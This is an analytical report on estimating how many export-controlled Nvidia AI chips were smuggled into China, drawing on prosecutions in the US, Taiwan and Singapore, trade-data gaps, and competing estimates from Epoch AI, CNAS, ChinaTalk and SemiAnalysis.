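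Revenue can locate chips in one special case, when a company makes a chip for a single country. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, so an estimate of how many it sold is close to an estimate of how many went there. The estimate still depends on which regional figures are used. Epoch AI puts H20s at about 13% of Nvidia's compute revenue from February 2024 to April 2025, partly because China's share of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024 was about 13% by billing address. Applying that share to fiscal 2025 compute revenue, at $12,200 per chip, gives about 1.1 million H20s, close to the million that analysts estimated for 2024. China's share by customer headquarters was 19%, which would give 1.6 million. Nvidia changed how it assigns revenue to regions, and an analyst who missed the change could overcount China's chips by half a million.

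The estimate of total chips sold worldwide is too imprecise to reveal smuggling by subtraction. A 5% error in the 2025 figure would be 500,000 H100e. Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs would come to about 225,000 H100e if half were Blackwells and the rest were H100s, so all of them could go missing without leaving a noticeable gap between the chips Nvidia sold and the chips researchers can find.

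## What smuggling prosecutions show about the paperwork

A chipmaker's accounts show only a chip's first sale, and a customs form mostly records what the trader declared. Prosecutors can search phones, obtain bank records and question the people involved, so their court files offer a rare chance to compare what traders declared with what happened to the chips.

### Accusations and admissions

Many US cases begin with a complaint, in which an investigator swears to a set of facts. A judge then decides whether those facts justify an arrest. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Fanyue Gong* (2025), for example, rests on an affidavit from a Commerce Department special agent. An indictment comes from a grand jury, which hears only the prosecutors' side. Complaints and indictments are both accusations. A guilty plea is much stronger evidence, because the defendant admits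 the crime, but the admission doesn't necessarily cover every figure in the prosecutors' press release.

Judges can also weaken a case without deciding whether the allegations are true. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions a decision that excluded key evidence in one of the five prosecutions, but it doesn't name the case or give the reason. The reason matters to anyone using court files as data. A document that investigators obtained unlawfully could still be an accurate record of a shipment, but if the judge excluded it as unreliable, researchers should stop relying on it too.

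### Super Micro's servers

The largest case is the New York prosecution of the server executives Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang and the broker Ting-Wei Sun, which the U.S. Department of Justice has tied to Megaspeed. The department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (March 2026) calls the executives' company only "the U.S. Manufacturer", but *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) links the men to Super Micro, a California server builder also known as Supermicro.

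Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. The defendants and the company's executives then wrote false records to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its site in Taiwan, and delivered them from there to the Southeast Asian company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

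The trade records could have been accurate until that last leg. US customs would have recorded an export to Taiwan, and Taiwan's customs would have recorded the servers leaving for Southeast Asia. The lie was about who would use the servers, and national trade statistics don't cover end users.

The pass-through company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors explicitly say that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Some writers, including Jack Burnham in the CyberScoop opinion piece *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), treat the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. The true amount is probably between the two figures, because the $510 million covers only about three weeks and only servers assembled in the United States. Those weeks ended just as the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect,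 so the group may have been hurrying for the same reason as Megaspeed.

Super Micro's compliance team inspected the buyer's stock in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say the inspectors saw replicas that didn't work, because the real servers had already gone to China. According to the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

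That count gives a rough check on the amount diverted. If all 2,107 were replicas of eight-GPU servers, and the real ones cost $270,000 (the earlier H100 price) to $400,000 (eight B200s at $50,000 each), the missing hardware would be worth $570 million to $840 million. This is more than prosecutors expressly say went to China that spring, but only a quarter to a third of the $2.5 billion. The audit may have left out some of the buyer's warehouses, and some of the servers it counted may have been real.

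The Commerce Department did its own inspection in December 2025. A recording from the day before allegedly shows Sun and others putting new serial-number labels on the replicas. Prosecutors say Sun answered questions during the inspection while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The obstruction count, which wasn't among the charges announced in March, probably concerns the staged inspection. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* noted that the terms of any cooperation were still secret that week. EconoTimes later reported that Sun's plea agreement,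 dated 12 November, requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large in Taiwan.

### Taiwan's 130 servers

Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people over a smaller scheme involving 130 servers with B300s, a newer Blackwell chip than the B200. According to the Associated Press's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), prosecutors counted 74 servers that reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. The other 56 are still in Taiwan after a failed attempt to send them.

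The accused include an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro. Prosecutors say that the manager authorised the release of the chips, that some defendants set up a company in Japan, and that some created fake websites and supplied false information. The prosecutors' document mentions a rule requiring company staff to visit any customer buying more than eight high-end servers. Such a rule helps keep the records accurate only if the staff who apply it are honest.

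The 58 servers that went through Indonesia or Japan should appear in Taiwan's trade statistics as ordinary exports to those countries. The 16 that went directly are harder to explain, because there was no intermediate country to declare. The exporter may have lied about the goods or the destination, or the declaration may have been accurate and nobody acted on it.

Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four of the nine defendants. The charges date from 24 August 2026 and have not been proven. Nvidia said it would work with Taiwan's authorities to resolve them, and Super Micro said its cooperation had led to the arrests of its two former employees.

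### Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper

The case against the Houston company Hao Global is better established, because the company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that Hsu and others exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025. The shipping papers misdescribed the goods and the recipients. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, reports that some labels read "adapter modules".

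The $160 million therefore includes chips that may never have reached China. Investigators seized more than $50 million of GPUs in the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper. If all of those came from Hsu's shipments, up to $110 million of chips reached China, but some of the seized chips may have belonged to other people. Bank records show that Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China.

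Operation Gatekeeper also led to charges against Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. Prosecutors say intermediaries bought GPUs by claiming the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that didn't exist, and the export papers listed the goods as generic computer parts. A researcher working from the sellers' records would have counted some of these chips in the American compute stock.

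The U.S. Department of Justice's complaint against Yuan, *United States of America v. Benlin Yuan* (2025), covers conduct from November 2023 onwards. He allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled GPUs for a logistics company in Hong Kong. Such inspections suggest that smugglers check what is in the boxes, so someone in the chain may have an accurate private record of goods that the official papers describe falsely.

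The government's change of policy has complicated the prosecutions. In June 2026 a Houston judge ordered prosecutors in an Nvidia smuggling case, probably one of those from Operation Gatekeeper, to give the defence private White House communications about selling chips to China. He had indicated that he would dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that he reversed himself on 15 June and delayed the trial. A dismissal would have left one fewer case to count, for a reason unrelated to where the chips went.

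### Buyers with false stories in Florida and Singapore

In Tampa, Florida, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li allegedly used a company called Janford Realtor to buy GPUs. EconoTimes reports that Janford had never completed a property deal. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the pair exported 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two more attempted exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s.

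The U.S. Department of Justice says the group lied about the destination and received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Divided among the 400 A100s, that is about $9,700 each. If the transfers also covered the 50 H200s, at around $30,000 each, only about $6,000 would be left for each A100. The group may have found cheap old stock, or some of the money may have come by another route. The government wants to confiscate the 50 H200s, and their number is the most reliable figure in the case because officials can count them. The rest were still allegations in EconoTimes's account of December 2026.

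Singapore's 2025 case over $390 million of servers is about fraud against the sellers. According to Fortune, law minister K Shanmugam said the accused had misled suppliers about who would use the servers, which were made by Dell and Super Micro. The investigation began with an anonymous tip, and Shanmugam described it as independent of US export controls.

Prosecutors in Singapore could win by proving that the buyers lied to the sellers, even if nobody found the servers. In March 2025 Shanmugam said only that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips". A conviction would be good evidence that the purchase records were false but only weak evidence that the servers went to China.

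### How many chips each case involved

Only the Florida case includes a chip count. The Taiwanese prosecutors count servers, and the other authorities mostly give dollar amounts. The estimates below assume eight GPUs per server. They also assume $34,000 to $50,000 per GPU for the Super Micro case, which included Blackwells, and $25,000 to $34,000 for the Hao Global and Singapore cases.

| Case | Amount given | Number of GPUs | What the amount covers |
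|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | At least $510 million | 10,000–15,000 | Servers allegedly sent to China in spring 2025 |
| Taiwan | 74 servers | 592 | Servers that allegedly reached China |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million | 4,700–6,400 | GPUs exported or nearly exported |
| Florida | 400 A100s | 400 | GPUs allegedly sent to China |
| Singapore | $390 million | 11,500–15,600 | Servers sent to Malaysia, if all held AI chips |

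The A100 is much weaker than the others. Its TPP is 4,992, or 0.32 H100e, so the 400 chips in the Florida case had about as much computing power as 16 H100 servers.

These amounts measure different things, so their sum would mean little. Dennis's total of $974 million for four American cases, for example, combines the $510 million of servers allegedly sent to China, the $160 million that includes failed exports, the $3.89 million of payments in Florida, and $300 million from a newer case. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of the owner of a California technology company in the newer case.

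### Which records survive a dishonest trader

A false declaration can be hard to spot because an honest one would look the same. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which the papers named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Prosecutors said shipments to those countries did not need a licence at the time, so the declaration seemed valid when the goods left and customs officers had no licence to check it against.

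| Record | What a dishonest trader can falsify | What usually stays accurate |
|---|---|---|
| End-user statement | The user, the purpose and the location | Little, except who signed it |
| Customs entry and trade totals | The goods, the value, the recipient and the destination | The next stop, if the trader needs the goods to arrive there |
| Seller's invoices and revenue | The real customer behind the buyer | How many servers the seller sold, and for how much |
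| Bank transfers | The stated reason for payment | The amount, the date and the accounts |
| Warehouse count | The labels, and even the servers | The number of objects in the room |
| Seized goods | The label on the box | The chips themselves |

Smuggling distorts chipmakers' revenue figures less than the other sources covered so far. In every one of these cases, a real company sold real chips and was paid for them, so the sales belong in the worldwide total. The buyer's lie affects only where an analyst thinks the chips went.

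National trade totals are less reliable. The Super Micro and Florida cases allegedly involved false end users or destinations, which can leave the total for the first leg of the shipment correct. Hao Global's papers also misdescribed the goods, which can keep them from being counted under the product code that analysts watch.

Investigators can at least check the companies named in shipment records. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* announced charges in a case involving the Los Angeles company ALX Solutions and tens of millions of dollars of chips. Prosecutors say the company told its supplier that its customers were in Singapore and Japan. The Sun's *Two Chinese nationals charged for illegal Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reports that one of its invoices, for $28,453,855, named a customer in Singapore. US export control officers there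 couldn't confirm that the shipment had arrived, and the customer didn't exist at the listed address.

The Sun says ALX bought more than 200 H100 chips from Super Micro, but 200 H100s at $34,000 each would cost only $6.8 million, much less than the invoice total. Either the invoice covered many other goods, or "chips" may be the wrong unit.

Private messages can reveal more than any trade record because their writers don't expect officials to read them. In a case that became public in March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice accuses three men of using the names of Thai companies to buy servers for China. One of them allegedly suggested recruiting front companies in a message that mentioned China. His partner, Stanley Yi Zheng, replied "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA," according to Gerut.

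In October 2023, the group allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which would have needed a licence for export to China. The order failed because of a company's compliance checks, and so did a later one for 500 servers. These orders are evidence of demand, but they should not be counted in an estimate of the chips in China.

The licensing rule of November 2026 will create more records, but not all of them will be trustworthy. According to EconoTimes, it covers Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. The rule lets officials examine a buyer before the servers leave, which might have exposed the pass-through company in the Super Micro case, but the applicant still supplies the buyer's name and purpose. The rule also wouldn't cover Japan, which eight of the servers in the Taiwanese case passed through.

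### Counting servers and testing them

If prosecutors in the Super Micro case are right, a team from the company that built the servers counted more than two thousand machines and mistook replicas for real servers. A label with the right serial number wouldn't have proved that a machine was real, since someone could move the label to a replica.

An inspector who uses software to read the chips' identification numbers doesn't need to test every server. If all of them were replicas, testing one would be enough. If only a fraction f were replicas, and the inspector picked n servers at random, the chance of missing all the replicas would be roughly

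(1 − f)ⁿ.

If 10% of the servers were replicas, testing 22 servers would miss them all about 10% of the time (0.9²²). The inspector would therefore learn more from this test than from counting all 2,107 labels. But the inspector has to choose the servers and compare the numbers with a list from the builder, and the test can't stop the owner from moving the servers the next day.

### Why these cases came to light

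Most of the American cases involve a US seller, a US warehouse, or a defendant living in the country, all of which American investigators could reach. The $510 million in the Super Micro case covers only servers assembled in the United States, perhaps because their export is easier to prosecute. A trader in Vietnam who bought from a Taiwanese builder and paid from a bank in Hong Kong would leave far less evidence that American investigators could get. US export law might still cover the chips, but prosecutors would depend on foreign governments for records and arrests.

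Super Micro servers appear in the New York, Taiwan, Los Angeles and Singapore cases. Smugglers may prefer them, but the smuggling may also be easier to detect because Super Micro is an American company that keeps detailed sales records and cooperates with investigators. The cases alone can't separate these two explanations.

Informants also affect which cases investigators find. Singapore's police acted on a tip, and Sun has agreed to give prosecutors information. One arrest can lead investigators to other members of the same network, but not to unconnected networks. Researchers would therefore learn less about smuggling as a whole from ten cases that grew out of one informant's evidence than from ten found independently.

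Enforcement agencies also have limited money. Burnham puts federal spending on policing export controls at $122 million in 2025, less than a quarter of the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in three weeks of the Super Micro scheme. He also says export law doesn't stop Chinese companies from buying chips inside the United States, so officials often have to wait until someone tries to export them.

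Gerut reports that Congress approved an extra $44 million for BIS, the US export-control office, with provision for new officers in Taiwan and Finland. For fiscal 2027, the administration wants BIS to have $450 million and 1,077 posts, about twice the current export-control staff. If BIS gets them, the number of cases could rise even while smuggling falls.

Penalty totals are an even poorer measure because they include cases that weren't about smuggled AI chips. In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million of penalties and forfeitures over illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China. Of this, $252 million came from Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories. Another case, with $95 million in payments, involved chip-design technology from Cadence.

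Cases also become public late. The last of the Florida A100s left in January 2025, about ten months before charges became public. The Thai orders began in October 2023, 29 months before the arrests. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in such investigations, told Gerut that most cases take years to develop. Much of the smuggling in 2026 may therefore not appear in court files until 2028 or later.

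## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China

Court files and shipment records cover only detected smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed attempt to estimate a total that includes undetected smuggling, puts it at about 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Researchers have two ways to reach a total. One starts with known diversions and scales them up:

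chips smuggled = chips in known cases × share that is real ÷ detection rate.

The detection rate is the share of all smuggling that investigators or journalists have found. The other method starts with sellers inside China:

chips smuggled = number of sellers × chips each one sells ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through sellers.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so the two methods should give similar estimates.

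### From 12,500 chips to 140,000

*AI Chip Smuggling Into China*, a 2023 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described smuggling as limited but likely to increase if demand grew. In October 2023, the researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. By August 2024, American news outlets had reported on three brokers whose deals alone totaled 9,200 chips.

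In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist estimated in a CNAS publication that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, 11 times the earlier figure. The estimate rose because journalists had found a busy market with many sellers, not because anyone had since counted the chips.

The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips and had spoken to 25 of them. CNAS assumed that the true number was between 38 and 150, and that the average seller moved between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The middle of each range, using the geometric mean, gives

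75.5 sellers × 1,565 chips ≈ 118,000 chips.

CNAS also allowed for a 20% chance that fake cloud companies were ordering tens of thousands of chips at a time, and a 5% chance that its whole approach was wrong. Its median estimate was about 140,000 smuggled chips.

The range of sales per seller affects the estimate far more than the number of sellers. Seventy sellers would move 14,000 chips a year at the bottom of the range and 840,000 at the top. CNAS estimated from the news reports that sellers averaged only about 200 chips a year, but it put most of its range above that because single orders of 2,000 or more appeared repeatedly. Journalists are more likely to hear about big orders than small ones, but the biggest smugglers may avoid journalists altogether.

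CNAS also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on one of the sites gave their stock, which averaged 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for cards. Applied to every listing, that gives

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 GPUs.

This number deserves little weight because some listings were probably fake and several brokers may have been advertising the same stock. CNAS calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable" and uses it mainly to show that a market existed.

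Prices are probably better evidence of how many chips were smuggled. According to CNAS, smuggled chips in 2024 didn't cost much more than legal ones in the United States, and sellers could deliver within weeks. If only a few thousand chips had been reaching China, where demand was far higher, buyers would have bid the price up. H200 server prices had tripled by November 2026, which suggests that supply later tightened relative to demand.

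### The known cases

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025 totals about 157,000 chips and excludes attempts known to have failed.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia and Li Ming | 15,600 | 15,600 |
| Three brokers in press reports | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
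| Florida case and two small sellers | 466 | 147 |
| Epoch AI's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

(The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. Epoch AI counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100e, slightly more than the 2.3 that its TPP implies.)

Two cases account for 90% of the computing power, and the figures for both are uncertain. The Super Micro row covers the full $2.5 billion of servers, not just the $510 million that prosecutors explicitly place in China. The Megaspeed row counts about 50,000 GPUs, the difference between the 136,000 in customs records and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found. That is fewer than the 60,000 or more missing Blackwells, apparently because Nvidia found more older chips than the customs records listed.

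The Aperia and Li Ming rows, valued at $250 million and $140 million, add up to $390 million, so they almost certainly describe the Singapore fraud case. Epoch AI converts the whole amount into H100s at $25,000 each, but when Singapore's government announced the case, it did not confirm that the servers held Nvidia chips or had reached China.

### Working the estimate by hand

Epoch AI doesn't count the doubtful cases in full. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, because the indictment says that "most" of them did. For Megaspeed it allows anything from none of the missing chips to all 50,000. Taking the middle of both ranges and counting everything else in full gives

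141,000 × ¾ + 111,000 × ½ + 28,000 ≈ 190,000 H100e.

Epoch AI then makes a general deduction for false or exaggerated reports, keeping about 80%, and divides by a detection rate of about 25%:

190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's Monte Carlo simulation gives a median of about 530,000 for this method, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The hand calculation is close enough to show which inputs matter. Here is what happens when one changes and the others stay the same:

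| Input | Range | Estimate, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% to 10% | 190,000 to 1.5 million |
| Missing Megaspeed chips that reached China | none to all | 430,000 to 780,000 |
| Super Micro servers that reached China | half to all | 490,000 to 720,000 |
| Accuracy of reports | 61% to 94% | 460,000 to 710,000 |

Nearly all of the width of the published interval comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. The 190,000 figure draws on years of work on court files and customs records, but the final estimate depends mostly on a guess about how much smuggling is missing from those records.

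### A detection rate borrowed from other crimes

Epoch AI bases its 25% figure partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects smuggled chips to be easier to detect than smuggled drugs, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can use the offender's records to find earlier shipments.

Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the servers were falsely declared as electric components. At $34,000 to $50,000 per GPU, the shipment contained about 240 to 360 GPUs, or roughly 0.1% of the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2025. This small share is a fair reason not to use seizures as the measure of smuggling.

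But the comparison with tax evasion is weak, because nobody inspects a random sample of AI servers in Southeast Asia, let alone in China. Some tax authorities do audit a random sample of returns, which lets them estimate how much evasion their ordinary checks miss. Without similar inspections of servers, 25% is a reasonable guess, but so is 15% or 50%.

Epoch AI also gives two versions of the range for the detection rate. The main text has a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a footnote has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The footnote probably describes the model as run, because 24.5% is the geometric mean of 10% and 60%. The median would equal the geometric mean if the model used a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed quantities. With 80% as the upper end, the median would be 28%. The difference matters for the low end of the smuggling estimate, which the hand calculation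 puts at 190,000 H100e with a detection rate of 80% and 250,000 with 60%.

A single rate for every case is also unrealistic. A scheme that buys $2.5 billion of servers is surely easier to notice than a trader with two servers in a van. If investigators have found half of the large schemes but only a tenth of the small ones, the total would be

(162,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5) + (28,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 480,000 H100e.

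That is still within Epoch AI's range, but nearly half of it would come from small cases that make up only 15% of the discounted list.

New cases can test the guess. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, November 2026) discusses The Information's report that Alice Huang's deals moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. If the report is true, all the chips arrived by the end of 2025, and none were already on Epoch AI's list, then at least 390,000 H100e must have reached China by then. The list, worth about 152,000 H100e after the discount, would cover at most 39% of that total, which would rule out the high detection rates and the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. However, the report is unproven, and Grunewald says it is unclear how far the 240,000 chips overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

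### Counting sellers in China

Selling a restricted Nvidia chip isn't illegal inside China, so sellers can advertise openly, which makes the seller-side method possible. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) includes interviews with middlemen and visits to repair shops that salvage parts from broken GPUs.

For 2024, Epoch AI uses CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers and their sales. For 2025, it widens the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer journalists were counting them. It also raises the upper end of the sales range to 40,000 chips a year for April to July 2025, when the United States was blocking the H20.

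The reason for the higher limit is the Financial Times story *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, from July 2025. The newspaper estimated from contracts and interviews that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion of restricted chips in three months. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* adds that the goods included ready-built racks. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of the sales, or close to 10,000 chips in a quarter at the average price Epoch AI uses.

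Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips (90% interval 57% to 96%) pass through such sellers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. This gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Sellers have good reasons to exaggerate. A broker looking for customers benefits from seeming large and reliable, and a fraudster benefits even more. Contracts are better evidence than sellers' claims, but a seller can fail to deliver. The method may also count some chips twice. If a large importer sells chips to a local dealer who sells them to a data centre, both sellers will truthfully report the same chips. If the average chip passed through one and a half sellers, the estimate of 700,000 would fall to about 470,000.

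Some chips smuggled into China may not stay there. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to sell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. These claims don't prove that any sales took place, but estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China should include any that were later re-exported, while estimates of China's compute stock should exclude them.

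### Blending the two methods

Epoch AI combines the two methods by taking a random draw from each and averaging the draws, giving more weight to the diversion method. The separate medians are 530,000 and 700,000, and the combined median is 660,000. This is higher than a weighted average of the two medians because both distributions have a long tail of very large values, which raises the median of the averaged draws.

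Averaging the two estimates also makes the result look more certain. The low end of the combined interval, 290,000, is higher than the low end for either method. A rough calculation with 60% weight on diversions and independent errors reproduces the published numbers almost exactly, so Epoch AI seems to have assumed that the errors were independent. That assumption is hard to justify because some of the same brokers and news stories appear in both estimates.

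A more cautious approach would pick one of the two methods at random in each run of the simulation. With the same 60% weight, the median would be about 590,000 and the interval about 190,000 to 1.9 million. The median barely changes, but the top of the interval becomes ten times the bottom instead of five or six times.

### Why agreement between the estimates means little

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that smugglers had brought about 452,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese policy and technology, added CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, counting each as one H100, to its own simulated median of 312,000 H100e for 2025.

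| Estimate, in H100e | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI converted CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips into H100 equivalents for the figure in the table. The result is lower than 140,000 because CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips were A100s, which are much weaker than H100s. Most of the difference between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates comes from 2025, when Epoch AI thinks about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells.

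The three estimates aren't independent, so their similar totals are less reassuring than they look. ChinaTalk uses CNAS's figure for 2024. Epoch AI took its 2024 ranges for sellers and sales from CNAS, and it thanks CNAS researchers and ChinaTalk's analyst for feedback. All three also rely on a few investigations by the same newspapers. If those investigations overstated the typical seller's volume, all three estimates are probably too high.

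ChinaTalk acknowledges that its estimate changes easily. Its median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e until the Super Micro charges became public, when ChinaTalk raised the lower limit and the median rose 30% to 312,000. ChinaTalk calculated the interval for its two-year total by adding the low ends for each year, and separately the high ends. This makes the interval too wide unless both years' errors go in the same direction, which they may well do.

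Double counting within Epoch AI's list of cases is a smaller problem, except in the case of Megaspeed. If the three brokers got all their 9,200 chips from other schemes on the list, removing those chips would cut the hand calculation by only about 5%. Epoch AI thought that Megaspeed was separate from the pass-through company in the Super Micro case, which Grunewald names as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. But the indictment of December 2026 alleges that the Super Micro group also diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed. If the two cases involve the same chips, the estimate falls from 610,000 to 430,000.

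### Newer estimates from late 2026

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on sellers or prosecutors. An importer has less reason to lie to Chinese customs than an exporter has to lie in Malaysia, because China doesn't enforce American export law. (Beijing's own limits on Nvidia purchases give some importers a reason to lie anyway.)

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares the two countries' records of their server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI hardware, it would buy 64,000 to 94,000 GPUs at $34,000 to $50,000 each. That is about 14% to 20% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips, which is plausible for one route.

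The gap has other possible causes. China records imports by country of origin, so the $3.8 billion may include servers assembled in Malaysia, or Taiwanese servers whose importers named the wrong country. Malaysian goods that went through Hong Kong could also account for part of the gap without any smuggling.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, makes a similar comparison and finds that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China. This ratio is weaker evidence of smuggling than it seems, because Taiwan's direct exports to China are small and China's figures also count ordinary servers that arrive through other countries as Taiwanese.

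Servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian data averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far more than an ordinary server costs and about the price of one with eight Blackwells. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at at least $11 billion or so in 2026. At $50,000 per GPU, that is 220,000 GPUs, or about 500,000 H100 equivalents if all were Blackwells, which would roughly match Epoch AI's median for all of 2025. But they describe only "many" of the shipments as direct imports into China, and higher memory prices mean that a dollar bought less computing power in 2026.

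SemiAnalysis also published a much larger estimate in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), which reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting models that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converted this to as many as 1.5 million GPUs, which assumes one kilowatt each. At 10 kilowatts for every eight H100s, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million H100s. An eight-GPU B200 server draws about 14 kilowatts, so the same power would run 860,000 B200s, or about 2 million H100e.

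The SemiAnalysis figure is therefore two to three times Epoch AI's median. Part of the difference is probably due to timing, since SemiAnalysis was writing nearly a year after Epoch AI's cut-off date. Adding 500,000 H100e for 2026 to Epoch AI's 660,000 gives almost 1.2 million, the bottom of the range implied by 1.5 gigawatts. But SemiAnalysis sells the model behind its number and has published few details, so outsiders can't tell how it traced the chips or whether the 1.5 gigawatts includes power for cooling. It also says that more chips have been shipped than it can find in data centres outside China, but that gap is very sensitive to any data centres it has missed.

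### Nvidia's denials

For years Nvidia insisted that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a statement the Financial Times quoted in July 2025. Nvidia also told the newspaper that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because it supports only authorised products. The Financial Times had found no evidence that Nvidia knew about or was involved in the sales of smuggled products. CNAS quotes Nvidia as also arguing that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit".

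The economic argument has some merit, since a large cluster of smuggled chips is harder to maintain, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well outside engineers can do the work. But independent repair shops exist, and buyers in China were willing to pay at least as much as legal buyers elsewhere, so they evidently thought the chips were worth the price.

Nvidia's inspections were a weak basis for saying there was no evidence of smuggling. CNAS describes a case in which a broker helped a Chinese company order 2,400 H100s through a Malaysian shell company. The order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia. The broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre and kept the GPUs there for some weeks before they went to China, so an inspector who visited during those weeks would have seen them there.

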